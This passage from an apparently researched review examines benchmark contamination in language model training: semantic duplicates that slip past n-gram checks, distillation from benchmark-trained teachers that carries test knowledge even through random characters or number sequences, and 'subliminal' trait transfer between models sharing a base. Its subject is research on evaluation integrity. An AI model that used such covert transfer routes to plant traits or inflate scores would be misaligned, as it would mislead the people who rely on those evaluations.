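| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% |
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% |
| MATH, training portion | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% |

CodeAlpaca is the clearest case of generated data in the table. It has 20,000 instructions with answers, written by OpenAI's Davinci-003 model. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and a CodeAlpaca instruction gives the same task in broken English. HumanEval's solution is a single line, while CodeAlpaca's uses a loop. The longest run of words the two descriptions share is "1 to n".

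This pair may not be a leak, because adding the numbers from 1 to n is an early exercise in many programming courses, and Davinci-003 could have produced it without having seen HumanEval. GPT-4 judged only whether the problems were the same, and Yang and colleagues did not train a model with and without the 21 matches. The 12.8% overlap shows that a generated dataset can unintentionally cover a good part of a benchmark, but it does not show where the matches came from or how much they raise a score.

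A 13-gram check would have caught some of the matches in the table. In the printed examples from MathInstruct, the MATH question is unchanged except for an added request to write a program. One match in StarCoder-Data repeats HumanEval's misspelling of "integer" as "ingeger". According to LMSYS, StarCoder's developers had removed files that contained HumanEval's problem descriptions or solutions. This file has a remark inserted in the middle of the description and a changed solution, so a comparison of whole descriptions would miss it. A 13-gram check would have caught it because the description's opening sentence is intact.

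The 13-gram check also misses some copies that a 10-gram check, another common choice, would catch. For example, a HumanEval problem and an exercise in the CodeExercise-Python dataset both ask for the sum of the character codes of a string's capital letters. The longest run of words their descriptions share is ten words long, "takes a string as input and returns the sum of".

### The phi-1 exercises

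Microsoft went further with phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, by retraining it without the texts suspected of copying test questions. *Textbooks Are All You Need* reports that the model solved 29% of HumanEval problems after pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned it on CodeExercises, a set of 879,500 short Python exercises written by GPT-3.5 in much the same format as HumanEval, and the score rose to 50.6%. Such a large gain from so little data raised the question of whether the exercises included HumanEval problems.

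The 13-gram check found only the four false positives, so the researchers compared the programs in two other ways. They measured the distance between embeddings from a small code model, which picks up similar descriptions, names and structure, and they calculated how closely the syntax trees matched. In one pair with a match rate of 1.0, the HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and the exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line. The solutions differ only in their variable names.

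"Textbooks Are All You Need" kept the embedding threshold fixed and lowered the required syntax-tree match from 0.95 to 0.80, which raised the number of exercises removed from 42,500 (5% of the dataset) to 354,000 (40%). For each setting, it retrained phi-1 on the remaining data. The table separates the HumanEval problems that had a similar exercise in the original dataset from those that did not.

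| Required tree match | Problems with a similar exercise | phi-1 on these | Retrained phi-1 on these | phi-1 on the rest | Retrained phi-1 on the rest | Retrained phi-1 on all 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 26.9% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| 0.90 | 93 | 63.4% | 51.6% | 33.8% | 36.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.85 | 106 | 62.3% | 52.8% | 29.3% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.80 | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 29.2% | 27.1% | 45.1% |

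StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 34% on the same test, and 41.5% with an added prompt (StarCoder-Prompted). Every retrained version of phi-1 beat both scores, and the researchers concluded that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance, even when contamination is defined loosely.

#### How much the retraining shows

Retraining without the similar exercises gives stronger evidence than counting matches, because it measures how much those exercises contributed to the score. If phi-1 had just memorised HumanEval from close copies in CodeExercises, removing them should have brought its score back down towards 29%.

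At the strictest setting, the total did not change, but the retrained model solved five fewer of the 71 problems with a similar exercise and five more of the other 93. The similar exercises may well have helped with the problems they resembled, but differences of this size could also be chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing only the random seed moved a fine-tuned model's score on their Greek benchmark by 7.7 points. By comparison, phi-1's largest drop was nine problems, from 50.6% to 45.1%.

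That drop is also hard to attribute to leakage. At a match rate of 0.90, the printed pair consists of a HumanEval problem about listing the beginnings of a string and an exercise about adding to each number in a list. Both use a simple loop, but knowing one solution would hardly give away the other. Removing 354,000 exercises because of matches like this takes out a lot of legitimate training data, and a model trained on less data should do worse even if no test item had leaked. Retraining a model after removing 354,000 exercises at random would have helped to separate the effect of leakage from the effect of having less data, but the researchers did not report doing this.

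The problems with similar exercises were also easier. At the strictest setting, StarCoder-Prompted solved 57.7% of them and 29.0% of the rest, even though it had not trained on CodeExercises. But phi-1's gap was about twice as wide, and it scored slightly below StarCoder-Prompted on the rest. Before the removal, phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder-Prompted at this setting therefore came from problems with similar exercises in its training data. Either leaked test items or well-chosen practice would be expected to produce this pattern.

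The researchers removed exercises only from the fine-tuning data. They did not change the pretraining data, which included textbooks written by GPT-3.5 and a filtered part of The Stack. Riddell and colleagues later found many HumanEval solutions in The Stack, and some of these may have been in the part that phi-1 was trained on.

A separate test did not depend on similarity thresholds. A team with no access to CodeExercises wrote 50 unusual programming problems, and GPT-4 graded each model's solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder, without the added prompt, scored 51%. On HumanEval, they scored 51% and 34%. One point on 50 problems is no real difference, though *Textbooks Are All You Need* describes phi-1's score on the new problems as significantly higher than StarCoder's. Phi-1 still matched a model about twelve times its size on new problems, which suggests that it had learned to program.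 Its lead over StarCoder was 17 points on HumanEval and only one point on the new problems, although GPT-4's grades and HumanEval's pass rates measure different things.

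## How common are semantic duplicates, and do they raise scores?

A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses the same problem as a test item, or a broader problem that contains it, in different words. Yang and colleagues showed that deliberately training on a reworded test set raises the score. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for duplicates that had entered by accident, then measured how much a smaller number of duplicates raises a score. They also tested whether duplicates of some test items raise scores on the rest of the benchmark.

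Researchers found semantic duplicates of most items in two programming benchmarks, and a 13-gram check would have left nearly all of them in the data. How serious this is depends on how broadly "duplicate" is defined and on whether the score gains come from leakage or from ordinary practice on similar problems.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. The later data consisted of two million prompts with answers for fine-tuning, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In total they searched about 260 gigabytes of text, in four steps:

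1. Compute an embedding for every test item and every chunk of training text.
2. Rank the training texts by their cosine similarity to each test item. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. For each test item, take 100 candidates from each of five datasets (two from pretraining, three from later training). These were either the 100 closest texts or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a duplicate.
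4. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, re-examine the pairs that the first judge accepted.

The first judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs the researchers labelled as the same task. It did worse when the training task was more general than the test item, missing 30.4% of such pairs for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP. The researchers therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

False positives can inflate the count, because a test item counts as duplicated if the judges accept any one of up to 500 candidates. Even a combined false-positive rate of 0.1% would give 39% of the items without a real duplicate a false one, and the researchers do not report the combined rate. This hardly matters for MBPP, where the closest text was already a duplicate for about 90% of the items, but it could matter more for Codeforces, where that share was only 28%.

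| Benchmark | Test items | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every item |
| Codeforces | 468 programming contest problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of items |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic puzzles | Verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of items, few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | Nothing similar |

MuSR's mysteries are long stories that a language model wrote from a tree of facts, and the solver has to decide which of two suspects is the murderer.

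The verbatim ZebraLogic copies mentioned in the first section were in the reinforcement-learning data. At least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger had a copy. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on the answer pairs, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the answer pairs, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning and the last 4.5 points to the copies. But the reinforcement-learning data also included many other problems, so measuring the copies' effect would require a second run without them.

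### How many would an n-gram check remove?

The researchers ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Method | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

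The last row includes two methods for comparing code that the researchers ran only on MBPP, where each removed about 0.2%.

The 13-gram rule removed 5.83% of the Codeforces pairs, or about 70 of 1,150. The percentages refer to pairs, so removing one pair does not protect a test item that has other duplicates. However, the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data. If that removed the copies an n-gram check can find, any n-gram check would look weaker on the remaining pairs than it is on unfiltered data. The earlier filtering can't have been complete, because the same pipeline still removed some Codeforces pairs.

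### What counts as a duplicate?

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Some of these duplicates are clear leaks. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice may eat only a cake tastier than all those she has eaten before, and the solver must work out how many she gets. A text in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data has the same characters, rules and numerical limits in slightly different words, so its writer almost certainly worked from the original.

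The definition also covers pairs that few people would call copies. In one MBPP test problem, the solver must find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the training problem counted as its duplicate, the solver must find the stretch with the largest sum in a list of integers. If each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes −1, the test problem turns into the training problem, and one algorithm solves both. But finding the largest sum is a standard programming exercise, the training text doesn't mention binary strings, and the solver still has to think of the substitution.

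A language model sorted the confirmed pairs by type, using all 1,150 for Codeforces and a sample of 1,200 for MBPP.

| Relation between training text and test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
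| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first three rows contain what most people would call reworded test items, and they make up 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. If every pair the 13-gram rule removed was of this kind, the rule would have caught about 22% of the reworded items for Codeforces and 0.3% for MBPP. The low catch rate on Codeforces therefore depends partly on how broadly duplicates are defined, but on MBPP the check fails under either definition. The researchers do not report how many test items have a reworded duplicate, and for Codeforces the share could be well below 76%.

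The definition depends on the task, not on whether the training text solves it correctly. The cake problem's program would print 0 for a single cake, although Alice eats it. One of the MBPP duplicates is a C function for the volume of a sphere that uses integer division, so 4/3 becomes 1 and the result is a quarter too small. Training on these texts would expose a student model to the right question with a wrong solution.

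Many MBPP duplicates are probably coincidences, which the researchers call "independent reinvention" in *soft contamination*, an early draft of the paper.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then scored it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions for the training texts.

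The researchers made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. For MuSR, GPT-4 wrote new stories from the same tree of facts, sometimes after changing branches that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote alternative Python solutions with a comment above each line.

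Each benchmark also had a related control benchmark, on which scores should rise if the model had improved at the general skill. MuSR's control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles; ZebraLogic's was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions; and MBPP's was HumanEval. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and ranges cover several kinds of duplicate.

| Benchmark (score before) | Training texts | Trained half | Held-out half | Control, before and after |
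|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, then 27.7 |
| MuSR (66.0) | Semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3, then 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, then 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Semantic duplicates | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 50.1, then 49.3 to 50.7 |
| MBPP (46.4) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, then 49.2 |
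| MBPP (46.4) | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, then 67.0 |

On MuSR, the score rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, whether the model trained on semantic duplicates or exact copies. The model cannot have memorised answers to the held-out mysteries from duplicates of other mysteries, so it must have learned something about this type of story. The researchers call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

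Their evidence that the gain stops there is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%. When a model scores this close to chance, a modest improvement in detective reasoning might not show up in its score. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control, because its science questions have little to do with logic grids. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

The ZebraLogic results are weak evidence that semantic duplicates raise scores. Most combinations of changes to the puzzles changed the score by a point or two, but applying all three lowered it by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that the three changes together made the puzzles too different from the originals. Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half the test, so many of the "held-out" items were not new to it.

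Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the held-out MBPP score by 7 points and the HumanEval score by nearly 12. Because the gain was larger on HumanEval, a different benchmark, it looks more like better programming than leakage. The duplicates also raised the HumanEval score more than exact copies did, possibly because varied, commented solutions are good training material.

The student's score also depends on the teacher model. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the MuSR solutions, the student reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%. On the benchmark itself, GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6%. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from imitating how a stronger model reasons about these stories.

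#### The missing comparison

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on the texts in Olmo 3's training data closest to MuSR in embedding space, and the score was nearly unchanged, at 65.3% or 68.6%. They argue from this that duplication causes the gains. But the data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, and the highest similarity was only about 0.4, so the experiment shows only that unrelated texts don't help.

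A fairer comparison would use new mysteries that duplicate no test item. The researchers generated 250 new mysteries with the benchmark's own code, but they do not report training on them. If training on new mysteries also raised the score by 20 points, the cause would be practice with the format rather than overlap with test items.

### A realistic dose

Half a benchmark is a large amount of leakage, so the researchers also estimated how many duplicates a model would meet in ordinary training. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts in the closest 0.1% were duplicates, which gives

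0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004,

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training texts.

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, after replacing 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second version of the data had four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a clean version had neither. MuSR was convenient because Olmo 3's later training data has no duplicates of it. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

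| Model | Half of MuSR | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Held out | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Held out | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Held out | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

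Semantic duplicates raised the held-out score by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points compared with clean training. All three gains are statistically significant, but the Olmo result is the least certain (p = 0.037). Olmo showed no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the clean Olmo model ended close to chance.

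#### How realistic is it?

The rate of duplicates per test item may be realistic for MBPP, but their total share of the training data is harder to defend. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries with worked solutions made up 5% of the training data. At the same rate per item, up to 10% of training texts would duplicate one of the 257 MBPP items, or fewer if many texts duplicate several items. The rate also comes from a benchmark of beginners' exercises, which are unusually common in training data, while the natural rate for MuSR was zero.

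The paper's own figures also leave some doubt about the rate. An appendix reports "tens to one hundred" duplicates per MBPP item in a search of some 350 million texts. If that were the full total, the dose would be more than a thousand times too high. But the appendix may count only duplicates found among the few hundred candidates the judge examined for each item, in which case the figures don't conflict. Spiesberger and colleagues call the rate conservative because their judge missed some duplicates.

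The experiment shows that training on 500 examples related to some items in a benchmark can raise a student's score by about 10 points on other items it has never seen. Developers who commission generated data for a particular skill could easily exceed 5%.

### Leakage or practice?

In the table, Qwen3 trained with semantic duplicates gained 13.2 points over clean training on the trained half and 9.9 on the held-out half, so only roughly 3.3 points of the gain depend on having seen a version of the particular mystery. By the same calculation, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain in all three models did not depend on having seen versions of the particular test items. With exact copies, Qwen3 gained 38.8 points on the trained half and 6.6 on the held-out half, so most of the gain on the trained half must be memorisation.

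Researchers disagree about whether the larger, general part of the gain is a problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that preparing a model for the kind of task in a benchmark "is not a malpractice", unlike training on its test items. But it makes comparisons unfair, because some developers do more of it than others. Among the 56 base models they compared, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K for the same amount of pretraining computation. After they fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

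A second experiment makes memorised MMLU questions an unlikely explanation for the lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, usually score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points because they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

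The GSM8K result is less clear. If the math problems in the extra training included semantic duplicates of GSM8K test items, the older models would have caught up through leakage as well as practice. Giving every model the same extra training makes a comparison fair either way, but it can't separate the effect of leakage from that of practice.

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on either the test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset. The MuSR experiments lack this comparison. They then fine-tuned each model on a separate training set. The table reports summary scores as ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and question scores as the percentage of exactly correct answers.

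| Dataset | Task | No extra data | Other items from the dataset | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | Summarising chats | 25.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarising news | 18.2 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a passage | 41.8 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Children's Book Test | Questions about a story | 19.4 | 44.2 | 52.1 |

In summarisation, the differences between the last two columns are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On SQuAD, training on other items produced 92% of the gain from training on test items, so nearly all of the gain came from practice at the task. On the Children's Book Test, the figure was 76%, and the remaining 8 points came from seeing the test. Palavalli and colleagues also replaced the correct answers with answers from GPT-3.5, a form of leak that n-gram checks would often miss. Test items altered this way then gave an advantage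 over similarly altered other items of 2 points on SQuAD and less than 1 on the Children's Book Test. Larger models memorise more, so leaked test items may help them more than they helped GPT-2.

Palavalli and colleagues count training text as contamination only if it provides a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item, which excludes text from datasets that are merely related. By this definition, the duplicates in the MuSR experiments contaminate the trained half of the benchmark but are only related training data for the held-out half.

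Practice can also produce a misleading score. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports an average lead of 27% for fine-tuned models over their base models. Most of that lead disappeared when the researchers first adapted the base models to the task, which suggests that the base and fine-tuned models had similar reasoning abilities. Models that had learned from a strong teacher, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. The solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for MuSR could therefore have taught Olmo 3 some lasting reasoning skill along with the format.

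Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the strongest objection to their concern, which is that developers may want to include every common task in the training data because a model that has practised everything its users need is useful, even if its generalisation is shallow. They reply that developers should then say openly that training and test data are no longer separate, and that skill at familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. That seems right for benchmarks that developers present as tests of general reasoning. It matters less for MBPP, because a user who wants short Python functions benefits from a model that has seen many of them.

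### Does the effect fade?

A model may forget leaked test items if it then trains on enough other data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data and compared scores on them with scores on similar questions they had left out. They measured the amount of training in units of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended. Many recent models train on more than ten times that amount.

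In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question spread through training raised accuracy by 18 points after two Chinchilla units but had no significant effect after 15. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies during the second unit. Five units later, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

Copies of test questions in the training data raise accuracy more in larger models. With the same 7 billion training tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers also added four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

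Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. The direct contribution of an early step to the final weights is multiplied by

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each of the t later steps and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 5% of the contribution would remain after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

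These results apply to exact copies. Nobody in these studies measured how quickly the benefit of a semantic duplicate fades, but there are reasons to expect it to last longer. A general method for solving murder mysteries is useful for more than one text, so later training may reinforce it. Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end. Spiesberger and colleagues found MBPP duplicates in all five of the Olmo 3 datasets they searched.

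Forgetting also requires new data. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of adding fresh text, the advantage from the leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset, as in the MuSR experiment, and little training may follow it. Olmo 3's copies of ZebraLogic were in the data for reinforcement learning, its last stage of training, so no later data could make the model forget them.

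## What if the generator has already seen the test?

A generator trained on a benchmark can raise a student's score in three ways. It can reproduce test items verbatim, reword them, or pass on some of what it learned through text on other subjects. A 13-gram check catches most verbatim items but misses most reworded ones. No search by wording or by meaning can detect the third kind of contamination, because the text contains no version of any test item.

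Recitation was already a practical concern with early commercial generators. Liu and colleagues searched TinyGSM for GSM8K questions because GPT-3.5 might have memorised them. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 models for examples of well-known language tasks and extracted more training examples from each newer version. They also searched the data used to fine-tune Alpaca, which had been written by one of those models, and found eight examples from SST-2, a sentiment benchmark. Alpaca scored 14.6% higher on SST-2 than LLaMA, the model it was fine-tuned from. The eight examples may not be the reason, since Alpaca also gained 24.2% on the CREPE benchmark, for which the search found no examples.

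Earlier sections cover the evidence on test items that the generator recites or rewords. A newer question is whether a generator that has seen the test can raise the benchmark score of a model trained on its output, even when that output is unrelated to the test. The experiments on this are small.

### Data Laundering

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, contaminated a teacher on purpose and measured how much of its benchmark score reached a student. The experiment had three steps:

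1. Train the teacher on the test items of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
2. Train the student on a different dataset, either MedMCQA (medical exam questions) or RACE (reading comprehension). For each question, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's logits, the numerical scores from which a model's answer probabilities are computed.
3. Test the student on GPQA Diamond.

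The student's training loss mixed two goals:

loss = (1 − α) × error against the correct answers + α × difference from the teacher's logits.

With α = 0, where the teacher has no influence, a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 25.76% on GPQA after training on MedMCQA, about the same as guessing. When it learned from the contaminated teacher's logits instead, it averaged 73.94% over three runs, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Even at α = 0.1, the small BERT scored 48.48%.

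The researchers then destroyed the content of the MedMCQA questions step by step, keeping α at 1.

| What the student trained on | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered MedMCQA questions | 74.75% |
| Real questions, random characters as answer options | 56.57% |
| Real questions, identical answer options | 50.00% |
| Random characters as questions and as options | 48.99% |
| The same repeated letter in every question and option | 28.65% |

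A student trained only on random characters therefore answered almost half of a graduate science test correctly. The result in the last row is within the margin of error of guessing, although *Data Laundering* counts it as some transfer.

The knowledge also persisted when each student became the teacher of the next. The fifth student still scored 72.22% with α = 1 and 54.04% with α = 0.6. A contaminated model could therefore affect students several generations later, as long as each generation learned from logits.

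*Data Laundering* has no control with a clean teacher, but this hardly matters, because a two-layer BERT could not have taught another one enough science to gain 48 points. A more important limitation is that the student learned from logits, which show how strongly the teacher favours every option. Customers of a commercial generator usually receive only text, which shows just the words the generator produced. Larger and more modern students also scored lower than BERT. A Llama model of 3 billion parameters scored 39.39%, and the paper gives no score for that model after ordinary training on the same questions.

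### Number sequences and unrelated instructions

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated text is enough. They fine-tuned two generators, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, on GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions. The generators then scored 56.57% and 64.65% on Diamond. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same models on the training portion of ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark.

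Each generator wrote two sets of training text. The first was 3,000 number sequences with no words, and the second was answers to 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. The students were a fresh copy of the generator's original model and a smaller model from the same family.

| Student | GPQA before | GPQA after numbers | GPQA after instructions | ARC before | ARC after numbers | ARC after instructions |
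|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.20 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 73.72 | 76.79 | 77.99 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.26 | 29.80 | 31.31 | 50.00 | 56.31 | 57.25 |
| Gemma-4B | 29.29 | 31.31 | 35.86 | 89.42 | 89.25 | 90.19 |
| Gemma-2B | 25.25 | 29.29 | 29.80 | 77.82 | 77.99 | 78.16 |
| Average | 26.25 | 29.42 | 31.06 | 72.74 | 75.09 | 75.90 |

All four students scored higher on GPQA after training on either kind of text. On average, they gained 3.17 points from number sequences and 4.81 from instructions. No n-gram check could have flagged the number sequences, since they share no words with any question.

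#### How much of the GPQA gain is noise?

GPQA Diamond is a short test. For a model that answers 28% of 198 questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 198) = 0.032,

or about 3 points. The gains from number sequences amount to between four and eight more correct answers per student. If the answers before and after training were independent, the standard error of a gain would be about 4.5 points, more than any of these four. It would be smaller if the model mostly gave the same answers both times, but Mansurov and colleagues do not report how many answers changed.

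Averaging the gain over the four students reduces its standard error to a little over 2 points, by the same rough calculation. The average gain from instructions is about twice that standard error, and the average gain from numbers is about 1.4 times. The students also started near 25%, the score expected from guessing, where small shifts in which letter a model tends to pick can change the score without any change in knowledge.

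Another reason for doubt comes from other students that Mansurov and colleagues trained to match the generators' logits on the same prompts. Logits carry more information than sampled text, so these students should have gained more. On GPQA, they gained 1.90 points with number prompts, less than the students trained only on the numbers, and 4.81 points with instructions, the same as the students trained on the sampled text.

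#### The clean-generator control

Training on any new text can change a model's test score, even if the text's generator has not seen the test. Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator they had not fine-tuned on the benchmark, but only for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Benchmark | Training text | Student before | Clean generator | Benchmark-trained generator | Difference between generators |
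|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Numbers | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 1.52 |
| GPQA | Instructions | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 | 5.05 |
| ARC | Numbers | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 | 8.87 |
| ARC | Instructions | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 | 8.02 |

With number sequences, more than half of the GPQA gain also appeared with the clean generator. The rest of the gain is three questions out of 198. With instructions, the clean generator produced no gain, and the contaminated one produced ten more correct answers. That is suggestive, but only slightly more than one standard error if the answers are independent.

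The ARC differences are much harder to explain as chance in the choice of questions, because ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions and the differences are about four standard errors. But they do not show test leakage, because the generator had trained only on ARC's training portion. Whatever it passed on was some general improvement at this kind of question, perhaps just at choosing between lettered options. Mansurov and colleagues also distinguish this from leakage and call it task-knowledge transfer.

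Most of these results also come from a single training run. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiments, changing the random seed alone made a difference almost as large as the differences on ARC.

#### Why Gemma gained nothing on ARC

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the Gemma students' tiny ARC gains to a ceiling, since Gemma-4B scored 89.42% before training, but that does not explain why Gemma-2B, which started at 77.82%, gained less than half a point. A simpler explanation is that the generator may have had nothing useful to pass on. After fine-tuning on ARC, Gemma-4B scored 88.57%, slightly lower than before. The Qwen generator had improved from 73.72% to 80.63%, and its students improved as well.

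This pattern fits the idea that students inherit a change in the generator. On GPQA, though, the Gemma generator improved by 35 points and its students by only 2 to 7. If the students' gains are real, unrelated text carried over a small part of what the generator had learned.

### Why a shared base model matters

Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through unrelated data. In the standard demonstration, a generator instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers more often names the cat as its favourite animal. The explanation with the strongest mathematical support applies when the generator and student start from the same base model, with identical weights.

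*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem about this case. If a student and its teacher had the same starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the output is about.

The reason is easiest to see for a student that copies numerical outputs under a squared-error loss. Let d be the small change that training on the test items made to the generator's weights. On any given prompt, this changes the generator's outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each output is to each weight. Since the student starts from the same weights, it has the same J, and one training step changes its weights by

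s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The inner product of s and d, which is positive when the two changes point in similar directions, is then

s · d = η|Jd|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the generator's direction, or at right angles to it, but never away from it. The prompt affects how far the student moves. If d was itself a single training step on the test items, the student's error on those items falls slightly as well.

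This helps explain how random characters could carry GPQA answers in *Data Laundering*. The two-layer student scored 73.94% with a two-layer teacher and 59.39% with a twelve-layer one, though the training settings also differed between the two. The theorem doesn't predict how far a student will move over thousands of steps on sampled text. It also gives no guarantee for a student with different starting weights, because the student's J then has no fixed relation to the generator's.

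#### Transfer between different base models

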